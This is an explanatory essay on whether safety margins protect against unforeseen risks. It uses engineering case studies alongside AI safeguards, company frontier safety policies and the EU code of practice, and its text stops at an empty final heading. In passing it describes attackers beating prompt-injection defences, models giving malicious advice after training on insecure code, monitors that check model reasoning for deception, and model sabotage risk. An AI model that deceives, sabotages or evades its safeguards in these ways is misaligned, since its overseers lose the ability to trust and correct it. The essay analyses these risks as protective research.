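# Do safety margins built for one AI risk protect against risks nobody anticipated?

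## Safety margins and unanticipated risks: the basic ideas

A safety margin is how much more a system can withstand than its designers expect it to face. Builders have added spare strength to houses and ships since antiquity, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now add similar safeguards to their models, such as extra training against misuse, filters, alarms and limits on what a model can access. Each safeguard addresses a danger its designers had in mind. An unanticipated risk is a danger they missed when they built it. Sometimes a safeguard works against such a danger anyway. This is incidental protection, and the question is when to expect it.

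A portable ladder's safety margin protects against some dangers but not others. OSHA's *Ladders*, the American rule for ladders on building sites, requires most portable ladders to carry at least four times their maximum intended load, and testers check this by applying the load straight downwards. The extra strength will hold a worker with an unusually heavy toolbag, or two people who climb at once against instructions. It won't protect a worker whose boot slides off a greasy rung or whose metal ladder touches a live cable, however strong the ladder is. OSHA deals with those dangers separately, through roughened rungs and side rails that do not conduct electricity.

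### Load, capacity and spare protection

Load is what a system has to withstand. Capacity is the most it can withstand before it fails in a stated way. Take a ladder with a maximum intended load of 100 kilograms that breaks at 400:

safety factor = capacity ÷ expected load = 400 ÷ 100 = 4

safety margin = capacity − expected load = 400 − 100 = 300 kilograms

Engineers typically set a safety factor against one particular mechanism of failure (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). The same beam may have one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause. Saying that a structure "has a safety factor of 2" is therefore incomplete without naming the kind of failure it applies to.

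Whether a ratio or a difference is more useful depends on the job. Air traffic controllers use a difference when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, while toxicologists use a ratio. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the toxicologists' usual factor of 100 to 1954, when two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that did animals no harm by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by a factor of 10 for the differences among humans. If a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight left the animals unharmed, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

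People also use "safety margin" loosely for any deliberate excess of protection, including kinds that have nothing to do with strength. Redundancy means having more than one part or safeguard that can do the same job. If a cellar has two pumps and either can drain it alone, it stays dry when one breaks, provided that whatever stopped the first pump does not also stop the second. Reserve capacity is spare equipment, staff, time or methods that people can turn to a use not fixed in advance. For example, a hospital that needs 20 nurses on a shift and has 24 can send four to whichever ward is overwhelmed, for whatever reason. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 safety principles from the engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: safety reserves, designs that remove the hazard altogether, designs that fail safely, and procedures.

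### What engineers want the extra strength for

If engineers knew the load and the capacity exactly, a factor of 1.01 would do. Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, give five reasons for going higher:

1. loads may be higher than the designers foresaw;
2. materials may be worse than they foresaw;
3. the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect;
4. there may be failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
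5. people make errors, for example in the design.

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with a probability distribution. But their estimates of how often extreme values occur are unreliable, because test data seldom show which distribution is right. Suppose steel bars have an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 15. Two common distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, both put about 26% of the bars below 90, and a few hundred tests would hardly tell them apart. For bars weaker than 50, the gamma gives about one in 47,000 and the lognormal about one in 414,000, a ninefold difference that the engineer has no data to resolve.

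Faulty theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are a different sort of problem. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. Decision theorists separate the two situations as risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the person deciding knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or too vague to use, and even the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, calls it the "tuxedo fallacy" to treat ordinary life as if it came with casino odds, and credits safety factors with avoiding the mistake. (Whether probabilistic design should replace them is a separate dispute; Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard the two as complementary.)

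The boundary between risk and uncertainty is not entirely clear-cut, since statisticians can estimate the chance of encountering a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The method comes from problems like counting species. A naturalist can estimate the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of catches. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to kinds of AI failure. If eight kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 trial sessions, the simple estimate is a 0.8% chance that the next session will produce a new kind.

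Their own procedure gives an upper bound, instead of an estimate, on *R*, the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and tests until the bound drops below ε. The procedure then guarantees that *R* is below ε with probability at least 1 − α.

This bound is useful, but only under two conditions. The trial tasks must represent later use, or differ from it in a way the developer can correct for, and a person or program must be able to recognise a failure. Even then, the bound applies only to how often new failures occur, not to how bad they might be. A developer can therefore bound the rate of unanticipated failures that already occur occasionally in ordinary use, but not the rate of those that arise only in changed circumstances or that no reviewer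 would mark as failures.

The fourth reason on the engineers' list is the contentious one, because it is unclear how a ratio calculated for one known mechanism could protect against an unknown one. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that it cannot be relied on to do so. On this view, an engineer who uses a factor of 1.5 assumes that the listed ways of failing are the relevant ones and that any missing from the list resemble them in size. The error bars do not account for causes outside the analysis.

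This seems right as a point about calculation, since nobody can derive from a factor of 1.5 how well a structure will cope with something the calculations left out. But a beam 1.5 times as strong as it needs to be will carry 1.5 times the expected load, even if the calculations left out the source of the extra weight. Fauriat's strongest cases are failures that arise elsewhere, such as at the interface between two models built by separate teams. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of surprise each side has in mind.

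### Three degrees of the unanticipated

The mildest surprise is a known danger that turns out larger than expected. The *Titanic* could float with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four. Persistent attackers pose a comparable problem in AI. Developers train models to withstand prompt injection, meaning inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts.

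A known harm can also have a new cause. Engineers knew that hot gas might escape through the joints of the space shuttle's boosters, but in Fauriat's reading, the analysis behind the 1986 *Challenger* launch gave too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave at temperatures colder than those in earlier data. Some engineers did warn about the cold on the eve of the launch. In AI, harmful advice was already a concern when researchers found that models given further training on insecure computer code offered malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

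Other unanticipated risks are new harms with new causes. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because older coolants poisoned people or caught fire. No designer anticipated damage to the ozone layer, which chemists predicted only in 1974. For AI, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests a possible example, systems that appear competent while they gradually weaken their users' scepticism. It is only a possible example because a risk that someone has named is no longer unanticipated. Clear examples therefore have to come from the past, or from experiments in which the people who build a safeguard do not know what the testers will try.

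Such experiments are scarce. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 standard tests of AI safety by how aware researchers were of the risk and how well they understood it. Of these, 170 measure risks that researchers know about and understand, 33 measure behaviour that they anticipate but do not yet understand, and only two measure behaviour that nobody foresaw. A high score on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence for or against incidental protection.

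### The safeguards around AI systems

AI developers rely on several kinds of safeguard, most of which were first designed for a particular threat. They have no single quantity they can increase, as engineers can with breaking strength.

Safety training changes the model itself. Human raters judge the model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. In adversarial training, developers also construct attacks, such as jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a refusal), and train the model to refuse them. The main threat here is a user who wants harmful help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so adversarial training depends heavily on which dangers are already known.

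Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material such as instructions for making weapons. The main concern is again misuse, especially to make biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models, including security, controls on use and real-time monitoring, because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help someone build such a weapon.

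Those were tests for dangerous abilities, which developers run before release to learn whether a model could, for example, assist a cyberattack. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. Company policies set these thresholds mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping human takeover, rollback and shutdown possible. A capability threshold triggers action only if someone thought to measure the relevant ability.

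A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's behaviour and raises an alarm. Some monitors look for customers with criminal aims. Others read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs that the model is misleading its users.

Access limits restrict who can use a model and what the model can reach. Developers vet customers to keep criminals away from dangerous abilities. They also sandbox AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by withholding abilities such as posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. Sandboxing guards against the agent's own conduct, which the designers need not have predicted.

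Bengio and colleagues write that a group of measures, among them access controls, continuous monitoring, layered defences and staged release, can reduce a range of risks, "including some unexpected risks". They make this claim for the group as a whole and do not measure how much unexpected risk each measure removes. They treat adversarial training, content filters and chain-of-thought monitors separately. This distinction may matter for unanticipated risks, because staged release leaves time to respond to almost any problem, whereas a filter for weapons instructions has to detect those instructions to work.

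### Where the new danger has to pass

The heavy toolbag and the live cable endanger the worker in different ways. All excess weight on a ladder goes through its rungs and rails, so making them stronger helps whatever the source of the weight. Electric current can run through the same metal, but the metal's breaking strength does not stop it. Whether any safeguard protects against a new danger likewise depends on whether the danger must pass through the part that was strengthened, and whether the property that was strengthened helps resist it.

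A safety margin can protect against an unanticipated risk only if the harm has to pass through the part of the system that has the margin. Even then, the new load must stay within that part's capacity, and the cause of the load must not first use up too much of that capacity. Tree stems meet both of these further conditions often enough to matter. Hansson's *Safety Factors* gives the example of trees whose surplus strength lets them stand through a storm even after insects have damaged the wood. For AI, training on insecure code is a difficult case. The resulting malicious advice had to come from the model whose behaviour safety training had shaped, but the additional training had altered that same model.

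Whether a sandbox protects against unanticipated risks depends on the harm. A sandbox that blocks an agent's connection to another company's computers stops it from deleting files there, whether the agent tries because of a misread instruction, an attacker or something nobody has thought of. The sandbox doesn't stop the agent from giving its user persuasive bad advice, because the agent can do that just by showing the user text.

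## How extra strength against one load can resist another

Strength is the easiest kind of spare protection to study, because engineers can calculate it in advance and then load a beam until it breaks. They have also worked out how structures strengthened against one danger would fare against another.

### What a surprise load does to the odds

A part fails when the load on it, which engineers write as S, exceeds its capacity, R. Both vary, so suppose that a beam's capacity averages 200 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 20 (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms). The load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and vary independently, so does the margin between them:

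average margin = 200 − 100 = 100

standard deviation of the margin = √(20² + 25²) ≈ 32

reliability index = 100 ÷ 32 ≈ 3.1

The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, where the beam fails. A beam with an index of 3.1 has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing.

Now suppose an unplanned load adds another 60 to the beam. The average margin drops to 40, the index drops to 1.25, and the probability of failure rises to about 11%. That probability is more than a hundred times higher than before, but the beam will probably hold. A beam with an average capacity of 160 would have had a 3% chance of failing under the expected load, and the same unplanned load would raise that to 50%.

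The stronger beam loses its advantage if whatever adds the new load also weakens the beam. For example, a fire that adds a load of 60 in fallen debris and reduces the beam's strength from 200 to 160 brings the odds back to even.

Extra strength also helps little against a load from a direction in which the part has no strength to spare. Concrete cracks easily when stretched, so builders put steel bars where they expect it to stretch. Weight on a floor slab stretches the underside midway between the supports, so the bars go there. Adding more bars there helps the slab carry more weight but does very little against a push from below, which stretches the top.

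### Replaying the Oklahoma City bomb

The Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City had floors of this kind, with no steel in the top of the slab at mid-span. It was a nine-storey concrete office block built in the 1970s, in an area where designers did not have to plan for earthquakes. On 19 April 1995, a truck bomb equivalent to about 1,800 kilograms of TNT exploded about four metres from the side facing the street.

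The blast directly destroyed about 4% of the floor area, partly by lifting slabs from below. It also broke three columns on the street side that held up a long girder at the third floor. The girder supported the columns of all the storeys above, so when it lost its own supports, the floors over it came down. In all, the building lost about 42% of its floor area. Engineers call this progressive collapse, in which a local failure spreads until the damage is out of proportion to the initial failure.

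Investigators for FEMA, the US government's emergency management agency, thought that construction methods used in earthquake-prone areas would have helped. FEMA's *Mitigation Assessment Team Report* describes the main methods: closed steel hoops around the bars in a column, continuous bars, and joints that can transfer force from beam to column. FEMA then paid for a study, *Earthquake Resistance and Blast Resistance*, in which Hayes, Woodson and colleagues (2004) analyzed the building as if it stood in downtown San Francisco and worked out where an earthquake would break it. They designed the strengthening "without consideration for blast resistance", and then calculated what the 1995 bomb would have done to the strengthened building.

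They compared several ways of bracing the building along its length. Two of the designs strengthened the street face, one with thick concrete walls that had large window openings and the other with a heavy new concrete frame. A cheaper design put two solid walls inside the building, either on its middle line of columns or halfway between that line and the street. In the journal version, *Can Strengthening for Earthquake Improve Blast and Progressive Collapse Resistance?* (2005), Hayes, Woodson and colleagues also tried updating the original street frame's details to current earthquake rules without recalculating the sideways loads.

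For each version, the engineers used software calibrated on blast experiments to calculate the pressure on every column and beam near the truck. They then deleted the members that would shatter or fail. A version passed if the remaining frame could carry at least twice the combined load of the building's own weight and a quarter of the usual office load. The doubling allowed for the jolt when a column suddenly vanishes. The costs below come from *Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building*, Lew's slides on the study.

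| Version of the building | Estimated cost | Floor area lost |
|---|---|---|
| As built | – | 42% |
| Walls with window openings on the street face | $2.37 million | 4% |
| New frame on the street face | $3.64 million | 4% |
| Original frame with earthquake-grade details | no estimate | 4% |
| Interior walls, halfway to the street | $2.30 million | 31% |
| Interior walls, on the middle column line | $1.95 million | 34% |

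The interior walls and the street-face designs all met the same earthquake requirement. An earthquake shakes the whole building, so a stiff wall can resist the sideways force from well inside it. A bomb does most of its damage to whatever is closest. The interior walls left the old columns and girder on the street side as weak as before, so the explosion still brought them down. The walls mainly protected the floors behind them.

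Even with the street-face designs, the bomb would have destroyed the column nearest the truck. The new concrete there was 61 centimetres thick, and the software predicted that the bomb would shatter concrete of that thickness from up to 5.1 metres away. The building survived in the calculation because the neighbouring columns held, though one bent by about a centimetre, and the beams above could carry their load across the gap. The 4% still lost was floor slabs, which none of the designs had strengthened. The earthquake work therefore greatly reduced the damage that had to spread through the frame, but the analysts assumed it did not protect slabs that the blast struck directly.

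In the table, the original frame with better details did as well as the expensive new frame. But the revised details also made the columns considerably larger, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the continuous steel and how much from sheer strength.

These figures are limited evidence because they describe a building that never existed, and in one case the pass was narrow. The street-face walls scored 1.9 against the required 2 when the engineers counted only the frame along the street, and 2.3 when they included the beams running back into the building. The new frame also scored 2.3. A larger bomb could have changed the result. There is also some doubt about how the real building collapsed. Penn State's *Murrah Federal Building* reports that engineers from the rescue effort published accounts of the mechanism that differ from FEMA's.

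The choice of threats matters more for the question of unanticipated risks. FEMA commissioned this work because it saw important similarities between earthquake and explosion loads. The study is therefore good evidence that strength can carry over between two dangers that engineers already suspected were alike, but it provides little evidence of how often a danger picked at random would be similar enough. Hayes and colleagues limit their numbers to concrete buildings strengthened for very strong earthquakes, and still recommend designing specifically against blast where that threat is known.

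### A steel building, and some real columns

A steel building depended much less on earthquake detailing to limit bomb damage. FEMA's follow-up study, P-439B, examined the effect of the same bomb on a steel office building of similar age and size. Charles Carter, an engineer who took part in the committee's work, reported in Modern Steel Construction (2011) that the building lost between 2% and 8% of its floor area without earthquake detailing and generally no more than 2% with it.

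Carter attributes the good result to a regular layout and rigid joints wherever a beam met a column. The building's designers in the 1970s had probably never considered a bomb. Carter is an officer of the American Institute of Steel Construction, which has an interest in how steel compares with concrete, but the work also included a physical test. When the calculations suggested that the nearest column would survive, engineers detonated a charge the size of the Oklahoma City bomb at the same distance from a full-size column. The column bent badly but stayed in one piece.

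Even in steel frames, the effects of earthquakes and explosions only partly match. The American Institute of Steel Construction also cautions in its design guidance that the two do not necessarily strain the same parts of a frame.

Both of FEMA's studies relied on the ability of beams to carry load across a missing column. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this ability physically and reported the tests in *Structural Robustness Large-Scale Testing*. Engineers built full-size pieces of frame, each with three columns and two beams, left the middle column without support and pushed it slowly down until the piece could carry no more load.

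At first the beams resisted by bending. In the concrete frames they then wedged between the outer columns like an arch, and as the middle column sank further they hung from the outer columns like a cable. *An Experimental and Computational Study of Reinforced Concrete Assemblies* (Lew, Bao and colleagues, 2011) found that this cable-like tension provided most of the resistance at the highest loads. It lasted until steel bars in the beams snapped. Designers who size a beam for bending ordinarily don't count its ability to resist load as a cable.

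The joints also turned much further before they failed than earthquake test data suggest, about twice as far in steel and seven to eight times as far in concrete cast on site. This is probably because earthquake tests bend a joint back and forth, which wears it out, while a sinking column bends it once in one direction. A capacity measured under one load can thus badly understate the capacity under another. It is harder to say how much of the extra capacity came from earthquake design, because Sadek, Main and colleagues (2011), in *Testing and Analysis of Steel and Concrete Beam-Column Assemblies*, took all four frames from buildings designed for earthquakes and had no ordinary frame to compare them with.

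Tests on precast concrete were less reassuring. Builders make the beams and columns in a factory and join them on site with welded steel plates. Bao, Main and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of precast concrete moment frames subjected to column removal*, modelled two such frames before testing them, and both were weaker than predicted. In the frame designed for strong earthquakes, the heat of welding had left the steel bars less able to stretch. When the engineers added this to the model, the frame's calculated capacity fell by 37%.

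In the ordinary precast frame, a few extra millimetres between beam and column had a comparable effect. The beams could wedge themselves into an arch only after they had closed this gap. The engineers had assumed it was 13 millimetres wide, but it was 19, and using the real width cut the calculated capacity by 35%. The building's design had not specified a width. Incidental strength may often depend on dimensions like this, which nobody controls because they hardly matter for the load the designer has in mind.

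### Brooklyn, Tacoma Narrows and the Comet

The Brooklyn Bridge may be the best-known case of a safety factor protecting against an unforeseen problem. Its chief engineer, Washington Roebling, designed the four main cables to be six times as strong as they needed to be, as Sayenga (2018) recounts in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment*. In 1878, with the cables almost finished, Roebling found that the wire supplier, J. Lloyd Haigh, was cheating. After inspectors approved good wire at Haigh's works, Haigh swapped it for wire that had already failed testing and sent that to the bridge with the acceptance papers.

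Roebling estimated that as much as 221 tons of rejected wire had gone into the Brooklyn Bridge's cables (Griggs, 2016, *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2*). Because nobody could take it out, he made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge, and told the trustees that a margin of "at least five times" remained.

Roebling's figure of five for the reduced safety factor is reasonable. The cables needed about 3,400 tons of wire, so the rejected wire made up at most 6.5% of the total if his estimate of its weight was right. Had it carried no load at all, the average factor would have fallen from 6 to about 5.6. Nobody knows how the bad wire is spread among the four cables. In the unlikely case that one cable received all of it, that cable's factor would have dropped to about 4.4 before the extra wires were added. Some accounts, such as the reference article *Brooklyn Bridge*, give the reduced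 factor as four instead.

Roebling did not choose a safety factor of six to guard against fraud. He distrusted Haigh and had warned a trustee about him, but he relied on inspection to stop a dishonest supplier, and Haigh evaded it. The spare strength worked because bad wire weakens a cable, and the cables were stronger than they needed to be. It also helped with traffic. *Physical Examination and Field Observations* (1947) records that for much of its life the bridge carried considerably heavier loads than its builders had anticipated.

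Other parts of the same bridge were less well protected. The towers had a safety factor of only 2½, according to the magazine STRUCTURE. On a hot day in 1901, several of the short rods that hang the deck from the cables were found broken through. *Engineering Wonders of the World* puts the strength of each rod at 60 to 80 tons and attributes the breaks to the bridge moving back and forth as its metal expanded and contracted with the temperature. The rods' ample strength against a steady pull had not protected them from years of small bends.

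The open trusses along the Brooklyn Bridge's deck also suited windy conditions. This was luck, because engineers in the 1870s knew very little about how wind makes a deck swing.

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had solid steel girders along the edges of a long, narrow and unusually light deck. Its designers made it strong enough to withstand the steady sideways push of a gale. It fell in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 68 kilometres an hour. Mason and Pagano (2025, *ME Summer Research Project*), who tested steel from one of its cables, note that engineers have long understood the collapse as an aerodynamic failure.

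The deck had begun to twist in the wind. Each twist changed the angle at which the air met the deck, and the air then pushed it further round. With every swing, the wind added more energy than the structure could absorb. The beam calculation above compares capacity with a load of fixed size. At Tacoma the load grew with the movement, so a stronger deck of the same shape and stiffness would have swung further before it broke. The bridge needed more stiffness against twisting and more damping, the ability to absorb the energy of a movement. Strength and stiffness often come together, so a much heavier deck might well have survived, but a safety factor against steady wind did not guarantee that. The replacement bridge of 1950 has deep open trusses.

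Engineers could have known about the problem, because wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. But the profession had come to treat it as a problem for small bridges, and by the 1930s designers no longer considered it.

Engineers at de Havilland relied on strength against one kind of failure to protect the Comet, the first jet airliner, against another. An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time it climbs into thin air and shrinks again when it lands. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, more than the rules required. Its engineers believed, as many others did, that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure.

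De Havilland ran a fatigue test in 1953, in which a section of the Comet's cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. Government investigators then put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized the cabin until it split. It lasted the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and the split started from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window.

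The test section had lasted so much longer because it had already been through the overpressure test. Double pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, such as window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which slowed the later growth of cracks. The aircraft in service had never been to double pressure, so they lacked this protection. De Havilland's engineers had proved the cabin's strength and measured its fatigue life on the same piece of metal, so their measurement overstated how long the aircraft in service would last.

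### Safety factors or failure probabilities

Many engineers would like to replace rules of thumb such as Roebling's safety factor of six, and they have a strong case. For the beam with an average capacity of 200 and an average load of 100, doubling both standard deviations leaves the safety factor at 2 but raises the chance of failure from 0.09% to about 6%. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, because load and capacity both vary, and that designers should work with the probability of failure instead.

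In FEMA-sponsored calculations on about 800 model buildings, the probability of collapse was higher in places with stronger shaking, even though earthquake codes raise the required strength in proportion to the shaking.

Doorn and Hansson accept that probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves. But they argue that it usually cannot provide an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

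Engineers who favor probabilistic methods concede part of this in practice. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that probabilistic design should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet designers still add separate provisions for robustness and quality assurance. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, defend the safety factor more modestly, as a method for reaching decisions on incomplete data rather than as what makes a decision right.

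The beam example suggests that removing strength a known load doesn't require can leave a structure more vulnerable to an unforeseen one. If better records show that the load varies less than the designer feared, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 25, the chance of failure falls to about one in 250,000. A designer who accepts the old 0.09% chance can then cut the average capacity from 200 to 170 and use less material. But if the unforeseen load of 60 is added, the original beam has about a 4% chance of failing and the trimmed one 33%. Both calculations of the 0.09% chance were correct, but they covered only the known load.

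This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about trimming safety factors, though hardly a reason to keep every old one. Spare material costs money, and the Murrah figures show how much its benefit depends on where it is placed. A designer who uses probabilities can also add a reserve beyond what the calculation requires, and then at least knows how large that reserve is.

Brehm and Hertle (2021) raise a different objection in *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*. They write that research on structural failures links by far the largest share to human error, which safety factors by their nature do not cover. Hansson, however, includes human error in his list of reasons for safety factors. Both can be right, because Brehm and Hertle are describing what the safety factors in the codes are set to allow for, and a factor can also absorb a mistake that nobody allowed for when setting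 it.

The failure statistics don't show how often that happens, because investigators study structures that fell down. If a designer forgets a load and the spare strength carries it, there is no collapse and usually no investigation, so the mistakes that safety factors absorb are mostly missing from the record. Even if safety factors absorbed nine errors in ten, human error could still cause most of the remaining collapses.

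Whether extra strength helps also depends on the kind of error. Haigh's fraud left the cables weaker than intended, and extra strength could make up for that. But De Havilland's engineers were wrong about what they could learn from a strength test. If they had tested the section at a still higher pressure and it had survived, it might have lasted even longer in the fatigue test and misled them further.

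## Safety buffers in AI company policies and the EU code

AI models have no breaking strength to increase, but their developers can create a safety buffer by promising to act early. Several developers have published frontier safety policies, which describe the dangers they watch for in their most capable models and what they will do as a model approaches them. The buffer is the gap between the point where the company acts and the point where it thinks danger begins.

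A company sets up a safety buffer in four steps. First, it chooses a danger, such as a model that can break into computer systems on its own. Second, it sets a capability threshold where it believes the danger begins. Third, it tests each new model against that threshold. Fourth, it strengthens its safeguards once a model comes within a chosen distance of the threshold.

Suppose a company sets the threshold at hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 80 hours. With a fourfold buffer, it restricts access as soon as a model can complete 20-hour tasks. In the terms used for the ladder, the ordinary safeguards have a capacity of 80 hours, the load is the model's ability, and the safety factor when the company acts is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The 80-hour figure is much less certain than a ladder's breaking strength (some critics argue that AI lacks the specification that an engineering margin needs),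 and the load keeps growing.

### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet some of these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's rules on margins are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply to "systemic risks", which are roughly dangers that come with the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm.

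For each such risk, a developer that has signed the code normally defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three parts of its reasoning. The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and it is less reliable if similar assessments have been inaccurate. The safeguards may fail if someone bypasses or disables them.

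The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't set its size. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must explain its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold. The regulator can therefore see a thin margin, but two companies can still choose very different margins for the same risk.

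These uncertainties resemble some of the reasons Hansson collected for why engineers use safety factors. A model that improves after testing is like a load higher than the designers foresaw, and a safeguard users can bypass is like poor steel. But none of the three uncertainties concerns an unknown failure mechanism. Developers apply the margin to the risks they have identified, so a risk they have missed gets no margin of its own.

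The code addresses risks it doesn't name mainly by requiring signatories to search for them. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. It must also compile its own list of risks by considering five broad types of harm, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and by studying incidents, near misses and the behaviour of models already in use. The signatory then sets tiers and a margin for each new risk, as it does for the others, or uses another test of acceptability if tiers don't suit that risk.

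Signatories must also run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, but the code ties these tests to risks that the developer is already studying. Open-ended tests of a model's hacking might well reveal a new way of hacking, but they are less likely to reveal that the model makes lonely users dependent on it.

### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three companies have some way of acting early, but they differ in how they define it and in which dangers they cover.

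| Policy | Dangers with thresholds | How the company acts early | Unit of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | One threshold applies once sabotage is "plausible" | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (still in use in September 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A High level comes before the Critical one | None; OpenAI describes the levels in words |
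| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | An alert threshold comes before the critical level | Time until the next round of tests |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no numerical buffer, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. However, one threshold is worded to prompt earlier action. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety once it is plausible that their AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company that follows this wording would act sooner than one that waits for proof of danger, but nobody can say how much sooner.

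Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the methods. A developer that uses three times the computation and methods three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. If a company with a sixfold buffer tests its models after every fourfold increase, a model that only just passed one test will still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next.

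Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. In its log of policy updates, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then growing fairly smoothly with scale. The next version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

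The change was reasonable in one respect, since a buffer that a company can't measure gives little protection. But outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had kept to a factor of six, while "sufficiently far" gives them no specific limit to ask about.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis its policy required above the threshold. This was a buffer in practice, because Anthropic did some of that work for a model it had placed below the threshold.

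OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI starts by modeling each threat and promises not to deploy AI models that reach its thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after a few days of tests it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a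 person guiding each step. OpenAI gained 25 days by acting when it could no longer rule out the danger.

OpenAI's policy may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties the buffer most directly to the speed of progress. Its alert threshold is meant to warn the company that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. If progress speeds up, the company has to set the alert lower or test more often. Doing this well requires forecasting how much a model can gain between tests, which Anthropic said it could not do with confidence.

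The companies' policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, while Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation. If a model became dangerously manipulative, Google DeepMind's buffer for that risk might catch it, but OpenAI's framework would catch it only if the model happened to trigger a threshold meant for another danger.

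### What reviewers found

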